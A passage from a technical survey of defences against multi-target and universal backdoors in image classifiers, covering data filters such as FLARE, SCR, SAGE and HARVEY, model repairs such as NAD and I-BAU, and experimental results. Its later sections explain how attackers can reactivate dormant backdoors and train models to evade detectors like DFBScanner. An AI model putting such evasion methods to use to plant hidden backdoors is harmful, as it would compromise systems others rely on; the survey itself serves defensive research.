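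The false positives in the failed tests look like whole clean classes. One class is 10% of CIFAR-10, 1% of CIFAR-100 and 0.5% of Tiny-ImageNet. In 13 of the 17 failures, the false positive rate was close to the share of one, two or five classes, such as 9.90% on CIFAR-10, 1.00% on CIFAR-100 and 0.50% on Tiny-ImageNet. Yang and colleagues don't analyse this pattern, but one would expect it if the fourth step failed to merge the classes and FLARE then mistook some of them for poison.

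The two teams' results conflict for at least one attack. Hou and colleagues report detection close to 100% for ISSBA at poisoning rates from 2% to 10%. Yang and colleagues tested the same attack, which they call SSBA, at 5% and found that FLARE detected 0.88% of the poison. Differences in attack implementation or network training may explain this, but a defender can't assume that either team's settings match her own. It is safer to expect FLARE to be unreliable at a poisoning rate of 0.16% with many triggers.

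### Subtracting what clean images can explain

A defender who has some verified clean images can use them as a reference. CCA-UD, which Wei Guo, Benedetta Tondi and Mauro Barni published in 2023, clusters the images under each label by density and then tests each cluster. It subtracts the average latent representation of known clean images from the cluster's average, then adds the difference to the representations of clean images from other classes. If the classifier then gives most of them the cluster's label, the difference probably contains a trigger.

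This test suits a universal trigger, which sends any image to its target class, better than it suits an all-to-all trigger. With an all-to-all trigger, poisoned 3s labelled as 4s would yield the difference between a triggered 3 and a clean 4, but adding the trigger's features to an 8 should produce a 9 instead of a 4. However, the clustering step may miss universal backdoors, because density-based methods treat points with too few neighbours as noise, and two poisoned images under a label are unlikely to count as a cluster.

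SCR makes a separate comparison for every image. The defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and extracts a latent representation $h_i$ from one of its late layers. For an image labelled as a 7, SCR looks for the mixture of clean 7s that comes closest to it:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \Big\|h_i-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j^r\Big\|^2+\lambda\|\alpha\|^2,\qquad \alpha_{ij}\geq 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1$$

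Here $h_j^r$ are the representations of the clean references, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ must add up to 1. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes relying on a few references. SCR then subtracts the best mixture from $h_i$. The residual should be small for an unusual but clean 7, because some combination of other 7s resembles it, and large for a 3 with a trigger.

A large residual can also mean that the references don't cover some natural variation. SCR therefore looks for a shift shared by many images with the same label. For each class $c$, it models the residuals as two groups, one centred at zero and the other at an unknown shift $u_c$, which it estimates. If the shift is suspiciously large, SCR scores each image by how far its residual extends in that direction and sets the threshold using the clean references. Replacing this directional score with the size of the residual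 lowered the average detection rate on CIFAR-100 from 99.87% to 15.97%.

With 30 clean reference images per class, SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned images in each of the 30 attacks. Its average false positive rate was 1.96% on CIFAR-10, 0.43% on CIFAR-100 and 0.23% on Tiny-ImageNet, and SCR removed nothing from the three clean datasets. After retraining, the average attack success rate was below 1% on all three datasets. Deleting the same number of images at random from each class left that rate between 59.59% and 93.56%, so the smaller training set does not explain the drop.

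The weak point for a universal backdoor is how SCR decides which classes are suspicious. It compares each class's shift strength $U_c$ with the others:

$$Z_c=\frac{U_c-\mathrm{median}(U)}{\mathrm{MAD}(U)}$$

SCR tests individual images only in classes with $Z_c$ above 10. If nine clean classes have strengths spaced evenly from 0.8 to 1.2 and the attacked class has a strength of 5, the attacked class scores 31.8. If all ten classes are attacked and have strengths spaced evenly from 4.80 to 5.25, the highest score is 1.8, so SCR keeps every image. Neural Cleanse fails in the same way, even though the clean references in SCR make the measurements for each class more informative.

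When Yang and colleagues removed the comparison and applied the image-by-image test to every class, detection stayed above 99.8%, but the false positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%. They restrict their claims to single-target attacks and leave multi-target ones to future work. A natural extension would be to compare each class's shift with the shifts in a clean dataset, as BARBIE does with clean models, but the threshold would need testing.

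The low poisoning rates in the SCR study can also be misleading because they are shares of the whole training set. On CIFAR-100, a 0.1% poisoning rate puts 50 poisoned images into a class of 500. In every test, poisoned images made up about a tenth or more of the images under the target label. Two poisoned images in a class of 1,300 would make up only 0.15%, and it is hard to estimate a shared shift from so few. Defending ImageNet-1K would also require 30,000 verified images at the default setting, and detection was worse with much smaller sets.

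### Using known poison as well as known clean images

Careful inspection of a dataset may turn up poisoned images as well as clean ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses both. Its standard CIFAR-10 test needs only two verified clean images from each class and two verified poisoned images, 22 in total.

Training a classifier on 22 images would only memorise them, so the researchers train a feature extractor on another dataset, CIFAR-100, and leave it unchanged afterwards. It learns to place pictures with the same label close together. For each suspect image $i$, SAGE then computes

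$$\hat{g}_i=\frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, s_{ij})\,g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, s_{ij})}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity to verified image $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE deletes the image if $\hat{g}_i$ is at least 0.5.

If $\tau=10$, an image with a similarity of 0.5 to each of the twenty clean images and 0.9 to each of the two poisoned ones scores 0.85, and SAGE deletes it. If its similarity to the poisoned ones is only 0.7, it scores 0.42 and SAGE keeps it. There are ten times as many clean images as poisoned ones, so SAGE deletes an image only if it resembles the poisoned ones much more than the clean ones.

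Han and colleagues tested SAGE on four backdoor attacks that keep correct labels and poison 10% of one target class, or 1% of CIFAR-10:

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Clean accuracy with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.0% |

SAGE weakened every attack but didn't stop any completely. In the same tests, FLARE reduced attack success to 4.5–10.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 45.9–55.1%, possibly because FLARE discards several clean classes when little of the data is poisoned. SAGE did better on attacks that use no trigger and aim to make the model misclassify one particular test image. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images on average, while deleting at most 2% of the data.

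The class balance of the verified clean images mattered more than their number. On those triggerless attacks, SAGE removed about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified set covered every class equally, and between 1,500 and 2,200 when the researchers drew that set at random.

SAGE's reported backdoor tests all use a single target class. The score doesn't depend on the target label, so the method could in principle detect all-to-all poison given two examples of the trigger. But the feature extractor groups images by what they show. A cat image with the trigger may therefore resemble a clean cat image more than it resembles a lorry image with the trigger, so the defender might need a poisoned example from every source class.

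Universal backdoors make this problem much worse if their triggers don't resemble one another. If each class has two poisoned images, collecting two examples of every trigger would mean finding every poisoned image by hand. The coded patches look similar enough that a handful might represent the rest, although an extractor trained to recognise objects may barely respond to a small grid in the corner.

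Finding the first examples also takes work. If an attacker poisons 2,000 images in ImageNet-1K, only about one in 640 is poisoned, so an inspector would have to check about 1,280 random images to find two. If STRIP ranked the images first and performed as well as it did on coded patches, the inspector would have to check about 210. Both estimates assume that the inspector recognises poisoned images. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had correct labels and altered features. A false label or a visible grid should be easier to notice.

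### Strengthening the backdoor to expose the poison

Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, train a model to be as backdoored as possible and use it to find poisoned images, whereas other filters try to learn what clean data looks like. Their method, HARVEY, needs no images verified as clean.

It starts with 20 passes of ordinary training on the suspect data. It then gives each image a loss of

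$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RCE}} = C\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the image's label and $C$ is a positive constant. HARVEY takes the half of the dataset with the lowest loss as its first guess at the poison, on the assumption that a network learns poisoned images more easily than clean ones. This half still contains many clean images.

Next, HARVEY trains a new model over 20 rounds. In each round, the model learns the suspected images and unlearns the supposedly clean ones that it classifies correctly. HARVEY then rescores the whole dataset. It treats images with a loss below $C/2$ as poisoned, which means that the model gives their label a probability above 50%. The half of these images with the lowest loss become the main training material for the next round. As the model gets better at the backdoor and worse at the ordinary task, fewer clean images remain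 in the suspected group.

By the last round, the model is so biased towards the target class that clean images from that class also have a low loss. HARVEY recovers these images using the model from the first round, which still recognises some natural features. The final model trains only on the images that HARVEY classifies as clean.

Zhao and Wressnegger tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, mostly with 10% of the data poisoned. Attack success fell below 2% in every main test, and average clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, about a third of the images the filter removed from the ResNet-18's training set were clean. The whole procedure took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 hours for ordinary training.

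Each attack in the study had one target class. An all-to-all backdoor could make HARVEY keep poisoned images and discard clean ones. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, the success rate of an all-to-all backdoor was still below ordinary accuracy after ten passes. If this remains true after twenty, the low-loss half will contain mostly easy clean images, and the poisoned images will be in the other half with the difficult clean ones. HARVEY would then train its model to recognise clean images and keep the images that this model fits poorly. If all 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images were among the 25,000 kept as clean, the poisoning rate would double from 10% to 20%.

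This is a prediction, since later rounds might correct a poor start. The same could happen with a universal backdoor, because networks did not learn the coded or random ImageNet patches before the ordinary task. A defender could check for the problem by planting a small all-to-all backdoor and seeing which side of the split it falls on.

### Restoring images instead of deleting them

Removing the trigger from an image could let the defender keep the image, which is attractive when detection marks an entire class for deletion. The usual tool is a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into realistic images. The defender damages the image enough to disturb the trigger, then uses the model to repair it.

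Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, do this for pictures submitted to a finished model. Their method works in three stages:

1. A separate, trusted model describes the picture with a list of tags and a more detailed set of numerical features.
2. A simple operation such as blurring disrupts the possible trigger.
3. A text-to-image diffusion model rebuilds the picture, guided by the tags, the features and the blurred image.

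In one example, a patch trigger makes a classifier label a church as a dog. The tagging model still lists "church", "tower" and "spire", and none of its tags relate to dogs, so the description can steer the repair towards the real content. SemPurify needs no access to the classifier or its training data and treats every picture the same way, with or without a trigger. It leaves the backdoor in the classifier, so the defender has to restore every incoming picture.

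*DataElixir* (2024) can work at this stage or clean a training set. Yu, Meerza and colleagues say that it combines label detection with diffusion-based restoration and can alter details of the image. Zhao and Wressnegger list it among the training defences that need clean reference data.

The false labels matter only when the defender restores a training set. A submitted picture has no stored label to correct, so if SemPurify removes the trigger, the classifier should recognise the church. In a training set, removing the trigger from a 3 labelled as a 7 leaves a clean 3 still labelled as a 7. The network can no longer learn to respond to the trigger from that image, but the image is now an ordinary labelling error.

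Restoring images without correcting their labels does less harm after multi-target attacks than after the single-target attacks that most researchers test. If an all-to-one attack poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, restoring every image but keeping its label would leave the target label with nearly as many mislabelled images as correct ones. An all-to-all attack would spread the same errors over ten labels, so about a tenth of the images under each label would be wrong. A universal attack with 2,000 poisoned images would mislabel only 0.16% of ImageNet-1K, which should hardly affect accuracy.

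A defender can use a trustworthy classifier to correct the restored images' labels. If she doesn't have one, she can keep the images and discard their labels. Zhao and Wressnegger tried a version of this without restoration, training the final model on labelled clean images and unlabelled suspected images. Attack success was slightly lower than when they deleted the suspected images, and clean accuracy was similar, but training took six times as long. If an attack leaves poisoned images with correct labels, they need no relabelling, and restoration could preserve data that FLARE would delete.

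Restoration doesn't require a clean majority of classes or a shared target, so in principle it suits universal backdoors well, but destroying the trigger is difficult. SemPurify's tests on image classifiers used five kinds of attack at a poisoning rate of 5%, including patches of 9 by 9 pixels on pictures 256 pixels wide. None of the attacks had a separate trigger for each class. The coded ImageNet patch has thirty squares and covers 3.8% of the picture, so each square is about 8 by 8 pixels on a 224-by-224 image. A blur mild enough to preserve the object might leave the pattern of light and dark squares visible. The generator uses the blurred image as a guide to structure, so it could draw the grid again.

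Image restoration should remove faint triggers more easily, but it may not fully stop a universal attack. Because similar classes have similar codes, a partly damaged trigger could still send a picture to a class close to the one the attacker chose. Counting only the pictures that reach the attacker's exact class would then make restoration look more successful than it is, so a test should also count how many pictures return to their true class.

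## Removing a multi-target backdoor from a trained model

Model repair is meant to remove the backdoor from the classifier itself, usually with only a small set of clean, correctly labelled pictures. In published results, several methods almost eliminate all-to-all backdoors on CIFAR-10, but repair leaves universal backdoors on ImageNet-1K nearly intact.

### Four standard repairs

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the clean pictures, usually with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These pictures contain no trigger, so the training does not target the backdoor directly. The defender relies on the weights changing enough to break it.

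Fine-pruning deletes filters that hardly respond to clean images, on the theory that they mainly serve the backdoor. The defender then fine-tunes the model to recover lost accuracy.

Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses two copies of the model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean images, then trains the other, the student, to produce hidden-layer feature maps similar to the teacher's. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) object in *Pick your Poison* that a teacher that still has the backdoor can pass it on to the student.

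Trigger unlearning starts with a search for the trigger, using a method such as Neural Cleanse. The defender adds the recovered trigger to clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and fine-tunes the model on them, so that it learns to ignore the pattern. This works only if the recovered pattern is close enough to the real trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that it often wasn't, even when the search had found a small trigger.

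Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD make no assumption about the number of attacked classes, but trigger unlearning with Neural Cleanse does, because it must first identify a suspicious class.

### Training against the worst shared perturbation

A defender can also unlearn triggers without choosing a class. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, propose a method called I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning). It alternates between finding one perturbation that makes the model fail on as many pictures as possible and training the model to resist it. For $n$ clean pictures $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, the objective is

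$$\Theta^*=\arg\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\leq C}\ H(\delta,\Theta),\qquad H(\delta,\Theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

The maximisation looks for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that most increases the average loss on the correct labels. The minimisation then adjusts the weights to keep that loss low. All the pictures share one perturbation, as they would share a trigger, whereas ordinary adversarial training computes a separate one for each picture.

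The objective doesn't include a target class, so $\delta$, like a UAP computed without one, can match either an all-to-all trigger or a universal one. Once the model resists one trigger of a universal backdoor, the next round can find another.

The simplest way to pursue this objective is to compute a UAP with the standard algorithm, train on it and repeat. Zeng and colleagues ran this procedure 20 times on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and it varied widely between runs. They attribute this partly to the standard algorithm, which adds up changes computed for individual images that can cancel out. The other reason they give is that the training step treats $\delta$ as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. This would matter little if the search found the exact worst perturbation, but in practice it doesn't.

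I-BAU therefore corrects the gradient, which determines how the algorithm adjusts the weights:

$$\nabla\psi(\Theta)=\nabla_\Theta H(\delta,\Theta)+\left(\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\Theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_\delta H(\delta,\Theta)$$

The term $\nabla_\Theta H$ is the ordinary gradient, which measures how the loss changes with the weights while $\delta$ stays fixed. The added term accounts for the change in $\delta$ itself. I-BAU estimates that change from the curvature of the loss:

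$$\frac{\partial\delta}{\partial\Theta}\approx-\left(\nabla^2_{\delta}H\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta,\Theta}H$$

This formula is exact only where $\nabla_\delta H=0$, where the correction is zero, and is an approximation everywhere else. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by pointing out that other optimisation methods tolerate rough estimates of curvature. The better argument is that it worked in the same CIFAR-10 test, where attack success fell quickly and smoothly, and a single update of the weights could be enough to stop the attack.

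### Small models with many attacked classes

Zeng and colleagues compared I-BAU with six other defences on two kinds of multi-target backdoor. One was an all-to-all attack with a patch trigger. The other, which is closer to a universal backdoor, had seven triggers, each with its own target class. The table gives some of the results on CIFAR-10, where the defender had 5,000 clean pictures:

| Repair | All-to-all: clean accuracy | All-to-all: attack success | Seven triggers: clean accuracy | Seven triggers: attack success |
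|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 98.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 85.4% | 82.9% | no trigger found | no trigger found |
| Fine-pruning | 84.5% | 66.5% | 83.4% | 73.2% |
| NAD | 75.7% | 2.3% | 77.4% | 10.9% |
| I-BAU | 80.3% | 10.5% | 77.4% | 13.0% |

Neural Cleanse failed in both tests, as expected when most or all classes are targets. NAD and I-BAU removed most of the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 11 points.

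The success rate expected by chance differs between the two attacks. With separate triggers, useless triggers would succeed about 10% of the time, so I-BAU's 13.0% is close to chance. In an all-to-all attack, a useless trigger succeeds only when the model mistakes a picture for the next class. If a model with 80.3% accuracy spread its errors evenly, that would happen about 2% of the time. I-BAU's 10.5% therefore suggests that part of the all-to-all backdoor survived, although Zeng and colleagues treat a rate near 10% as guessing.

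I-BAU did better on German traffic signs, where it cut all-to-all success from 95.4% to 0.04% and the seven-trigger average from 99.4% to 4.2%. Clean accuracy rose to about 99% in both cases because the clean pictures served as extra training data. NAD also stopped the all-to-all attack, but clean accuracy fell to 25.5%. NAD flips pictures at random during fine-tuning, which is harmless for cats and lorries but can change the meaning of a traffic sign.

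I-BAU is also fast because it doesn't search each class separately. Against single-target attacks on the traffic signs, it took about 8 seconds to bring the attack success rate below 20%, compared with 1,865 seconds for Neural Cleanse. It needed more rounds against multi-target attacks.

It is unclear how well I-BAU would work on a thousand classes. Zeng and colleagues limited the perturbation's L2 norm to 10 in their experiments. On a 224-by-224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, IU's default trigger has a norm of about 12 and the coded patch has one of roughly 40, so the defender would need a higher limit. Zeng and colleagues report that a large limit had no discernible effect on clean accuracy, but their images were small. The defender might also need many rounds to unlearn a thousand triggers, unless unlearning one coded trigger weakened others that share its squares.

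### Universal backdoors on ImageNet-1K

Schneider and colleagues tested the four standard repairs on their coded patches. The defender had 1% of the clean training data, about 12,800 pictures, and stopped if clean accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. The table shows how many points each repair took off the attack success rate:

| Repair | Coded, 2,000 poisoned | Coded, 5,000 poisoned | Coded, 8,000 poisoned | Random, 8,000 poisoned |
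|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 6.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neural Cleanse | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| NAD | 6.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With 2,000 poisoned images, the attack still succeeded at least 70.1% of the time after repair. With 8,000, the repairs made almost no difference.

Neural Cleanse and fine-pruning were weaker tests than they appear. Neural Cleanse selects one suspicious trigger to unlearn, and removing one trigger out of a thousand would lower the average success rate by only 0.1 points. Most of its 10-point effect at 2,000 images probably came from the fine-tuning, or from the squares that the unlearned trigger shared with others. For fine-pruning, Schneider and colleagues had to reduce the pruning rate to 0.1% of the last convolutional layer to stay within the accuracy limit. That layer has 512 filters in a ResNet-18, so they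 removed at most one filter if the rate refers to whole filters.

The settings for all four repairs came from Lukas and Kerschbaum, who planted a single-target patch backdoor in their own model and chose the settings that removed it best. A defender can do the same, since she knows the trigger she planted. Settings chosen for one target might not suit a thousand, but Schneider and colleagues found no significant improvement when they adjusted the settings of fine-tuning and fine-pruning for their own attack.

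With more clean data, fine-tuning could completely remove the 2,000-image backdoor within the two-point limit. This took about 40% of the clean dataset, or 512,466 images, which few defenders could check by hand.

Lin and colleagues tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD against IU's faint triggers, again with 1% clean data and a two-point limit. Attack success fell by 3.6 to 7.8 points. Unlike the coded patches, IU did not become much harder to remove as the poisoning rate rose. At 0.62%, fine-tuning still reduced attack success by 5.8 points and NAD by 7.0. This may be because small changes to the weights disrupt a faint pattern more easily than a sharp black and white grid. The attack still succeeded at least 84.3% of the time at that rate.

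### Why the ImageNet backdoors survive

The random patches limit what these results show about universal backdoors. They have none of the coded patches' shared structure, yet no repair lowered their success rate by more than 2.0 points. The links between classes therefore can't be the only reason the backdoors survive. The size of the task, the small share of clean data and the strict accuracy limit could explain much of their survival.

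The random patches still attack every class, so they don't test whether the number of targets matters. A single-target attack on ImageNet is a better comparison. Lukas and Kerschbaum tested one with a small patch and 4,000 poisoned images, under the same limits on clean data and accuracy. Attack success was 97% before repair. It was 94% after fine-pruning, 83% after Neural Cleanse and 69% after NAD, but only 23% after fine-tuning with weight decay. On the coded patches with 5,000 poisoned images, fine-tuning lowered success by one point, to 94.5%.

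The fine-tuning results suggest that a universal backdoor is harder to remove than a single-target one, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The single-target patch covered less than 1% of the picture, while the coded patch covered 3.8%. Lukas and Kerschbaum also seem to have planted their ImageNet backdoors by fine-tuning a pretrained clean model, while Schneider and colleagues trained their models from scratch on poisoned data. A backdoor added late may be easier to remove. A fair test would train single-target and universal models in the same way, with similar patches.

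Lukas and Kerschbaum also designed a stronger repair. It fine-tunes a copy of the model so that its latent representations differ as much as possible from the original's, while its weights stay close to the original's and its accuracy on clean images stays high. With 2.5% of ImageNet as clean data, this reduced the success rates of six single-target attacks to 5% or less and lowered accuracy by at most two points. With 1%, one attack still succeeded 48% of the time. Because the method doesn't assume a single target, it is a natural candidate for removing universal backdoors. They both worked on the universal attack with Schneider, but did not test this repair in that study.

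The CIFAR-10 experiments by Hou and colleagues look much more encouraging. These are some of their results for the all-to-all patch attack, with 10% of the data poisoned:

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.74% | 83.40% |
| Fine-pruning | 82.43% | 5.48% |
| NAD | 86.26% | 1.76% |
| SEAM (a later method) | 88.84% | 1.17% |
| BTI-DBF (a later method) | 90.40% | 1.57% |
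| FLARE's unlearning | 93.09% | 0.15% |

NAD, SEAM and BTI-DBF all brought attack success below 2%, but each lowered accuracy by more than the two points allowed in the ImageNet tests. Fine-pruning lowered it by more than ten points. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zeng and colleagues, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points, but a similar all-to-all attack still succeeded 66.5% of the time. The networks and poisoning rates were different, but the contrast suggests that the success of a defence depends heavily on how much accuracy the defender will give up. When Schneider and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet model, they likewise found a roughly linear trade-off between the accuracy loss they allowed and how much of the backdoor they removed.

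On CIFAR-10, a defence can sometimes remove a backdoor even under a strict limit on accuracy loss. Against an all-to-all ISSBA attack, which uses a different faint trigger for each image, BTI-DBF reduced the attack success rate from about 93% to 0.80% and lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

Dataset size matters partly because it affects the number of clean pictures per class. One per cent of ImageNet-1K gives the defender about 13 per class, while Zeng and colleagues had about 500 per class on CIFAR-10. The 40% of ImageNet-1K that fine-tuning needed comes to about 512 per class. Per class, the ImageNet backdoor is therefore less exceptional than the 40% figure makes it seem, though the defender would have to check about a hundred times as many pictures as on CIFAR-10.

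All-to-all backdoors may also be more fragile than universal ones. They depend on the model recognising the true class, so a repair that disturbs this recognition can break them. Universal and all-to-one triggers don't depend on it. In tests by Hou and colleagues on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning left a blended all-to-one backdoor with a 44.11% success rate and the all-to-all version with 9.05%, at similar clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it hardly affected the all-to-one patch backdoor but reduced the all-to-all version's success rate from 22.93% to 0.43%. However, the model had barely learned that all-to-all backdoor, and weak backdoors are easier to remove, as the ImageNet results at 2,000 and 8,000 images also indicate. The pattern did not hold for the CIFAR-10 patch backdoor, where the success rate after fine-pruning was 0.84% for the all-to-one version and 5.48% for the all-to-all version.

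### Unlearning the poisoned images themselves

A defender who still has the training data can skip the search for a trigger. Once FLARE has split the data into suspected poison $D_p$ and the rest $D_b$, she can use both parts to repair the model instead of training a new one. In each pass, she alternates between two steps:

$$\text{unlearn:}\ \min_\Theta\ -\frac{1}{|D_p|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x),y\big)\qquad\qquad \text{relearn:}\ \min_\Theta\ \frac{1}{|D_b|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_b}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x),y\big)$$

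The minus sign makes the model less likely to give poisoned images their false labels. It can also reduce the model's accuracy on clean images, which the relearning step restores.

Across seven all-to-all attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE's unlearning reduced attack success to 6.58% or less and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.7 points. The 6.58% was for the blended trigger, which has a slightly higher success rate than that even on a clean model. The comparison with the other repairs is uneven because FLARE's unlearning uses examples of the real trigger and relearns from about 45,000 mostly clean pictures, and a defender with only the finished model has neither.

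The repair also depends on FLARE flagging the right images. If it selected a clean class instead, unlearning would damage that class and relearning would reinforce the backdoor. This is a real risk with a universal attack that poisons 0.16% of the data, since FLARE has often missed poisoned images when the poisoning rate is low.

### Backdoors that stay dormant

A low attack success rate after repair means the original trigger no longer works, but the backdoor may still be in the model. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reports that backdoors remained dormant in repaired models and that an attacker could reactivate them after deployment. Reactivation was less effective when the defender added noise to each input image.

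Hou and colleagues cite such reactivation as a reason to clean the data before training. The same concern applies to their own unlearning step, which starts from the backdoored model's weights. A model trained from scratch on the purified data doesn't inherit those weights, but it can still learn a backdoor from any poisoned data the filter missed.

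## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

An attacker who reactivates a dormant backdoor is responding to a particular defence, but most published tests of backdoor defences don't include such a response. Researchers run the defence against an existing attack and count what the defence catches. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the backdoor to defeat it.

### Two kinds of evidence

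The two kinds of test are easy to confuse, because papers often call an attack strong without saying which defence it is strong against. *Universal Soldier*, whose detector USB searches for triggers starting from a UAP, includes tests on "stronger" attacks. USB flagged 14 of 15 networks attacked with Latent Backdoor, and Neural Cleanse flagged 11. Of 15 others attacked with IAD, whose trigger changes from picture to picture, USB flagged all and Neural Cleanse none. Both attacks are harder for Neural Cleanse, but they are older than USB, so their designers cannot have planned for it. The paper does not test an attacker who knows that the defender will start from a UAP.

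Most results on universal backdoors are also of this kind. Schneider and colleagues wanted an attack that needed little poisoned data, and Lin and colleagues wanted one with faint triggers. Both groups then tested existing defences against their attacks.

In such tests, a defence's failures are more informative than its successes. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so he should do at least as well as one who doesn't know it. If MM-BD misses IU models that nobody tuned against it, an attacker who has studied MM-BD can get past it too. But UMD's high detection rate on all-to-all backdoors could fall against an attacker who has studied UMD.

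Defences that compare the classes of one model, such as Neural Cleanse and SCR, rely on most classes being clean. An attacker who knows this can attack most classes. A universal backdoor already does this, so it works as an adaptive attack on these defences, although its designers had other aims.

The result also depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who only contributes images to a training set cannot control how the network learns from them, but one who trains and publishes a model can add any goal to the training, including passing a known test. A company that trains its own classifier mainly faces the first kind of attacker, while anyone who downloads a finished model also faces the second.

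### Attackers who train the model themselves

In an adaptive test by Kolouri and colleagues, the attacker had access to the litmus patterns and the classifier that uses a model's outputs on them to decide whether the model is backdoored. While training the backdoored model, the attacker penalised it whenever that classifier flagged it. The resulting models evaded the detector. Kolouri and colleagues give no figures for the detection rate or any loss of attack success, so it is unclear how complete the evasion was or how much, if at all, it weakened the attack.

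Kolouri and colleagues found that the outputs of clean, ordinarily backdoored and adaptively backdoored models still formed three distinct groups. The detector's weighted sum classified the adaptively backdoored models as clean, but a different classifier might not. They suggest using a more complex classifier or varying the pool models more during optimisation. Their evidence that the groups can be separated is a plot in a projection chosen to separate them. With a hundred or more scores per model, such a projection can show gaps that would not hold for new models. An attacker who obtained the improved classifier could also train against it.

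Kolouri and colleagues say this kind of full access is often impractical for an attacker, but that depends on how the defender gets her detector. They published their code and models, and anyone with a similar pool of models can train a similar detector. A public pool would let more defenders use litmus patterns, but it would also make it easier for attackers to train a detector like the defender's.

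Yu and colleagues did measure the cost to the attacker. They tried two attacks on DFBScanner, which inspects only the weights of a model's last layer. In one, the attacker penalises differences between the classes' weights in that layer, so that the target class does not stand out. In the other, he keeps the last layer of a clean model and trains only the layers before it. The first two rows of the table come from their main benchmark, which used a wider mix of attacks. The last two columns give the change in percentage points:

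| Attack | Dataset | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adaptive | CIFAR-10 | 90.16% | 7.14% | – | – |
| Not adaptive | Traffic signs | 98.41% | 0.67% | – | – |
| Penalty on differences | CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 6.06% | −2.74 | −1.44 |
| Penalty on differences | Traffic signs | 56.7% | 0% | −2.19 | −1.24 |
| Clean last layer | CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 6.06% | −9.38 | −2.73 |
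| Clean last layer | Traffic signs | 2.5% | 0% | −7.92 | −2.25 |

DFBScanner examines only the last layer, so it must give the same result for a clean model and a backdoored model with the same last layer. Yu and colleagues conclude that it can still detect some of these backdoored models, but this is doubtful. The few it flagged were in effect false alarms, because it would also flag the clean models with the same last layers.

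This evasion lowered attack success by 8 to 9 percentage points and clean accuracy by more than 2 points. These losses are modest, but the attacks had a single target class. With a universal backdoor, the earlier layers would have to steer every trigger to its own class through a last layer that the attacker cannot adjust. Nobody has measured whether the losses are larger with a thousand target classes than with one.

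*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) targets the many detectors that rely on triggered and clean images having different latent representations. A small second network is trained to tell the two apart, while the classifier learns both to give the attacker's answer for triggered images and to make the second network fail. Tan and Shokri tested the attack on two standard network designs, DenseNet and VGG, using CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, and present it as a way to evade the detection algorithms of the time.

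In principle, an attacker can hide a backdoor from tests on the last hidden layer without weakening it. If a 3 with the trigger produces the same values in that layer as a clean 7, the network will classify it as a 7, and no test on those values can distinguish the two pictures. The pixels still differ, so the difference has to disappear somewhere between the input and the last hidden layer. A defence that examines every layer, as FLARE does, is therefore harder to evade than one that examines only the last hidden layer.

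The attack is limited against dataset filters such as activation clustering and spectral signatures, because they normally use a network that the defender has trained herself. The attacker's extra training goal does not affect that network. His method matters when the defender also outsources the training, or when she uses his finished model to examine pictures.

Model repair has also had at least one adaptive test. Kolouri and colleagues report that the designers of fine-pruning built an attack that anticipated pruning, and that it evaded pruning alone. The designers then added fine-tuning on clean data, and the combination withstood the attack but reduced the model's accuracy. On ImageNet-1K, the universal backdoor with coded patches survived fine-pruning even though it was not designed to anticipate pruning.

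### Attackers who can only add data

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attacker can weaken the difference between the latent representations of clean and poisoned images without controlling the training. The question matters more for universal backdoors because the attacks on ImageNet-1K also work by adding data.

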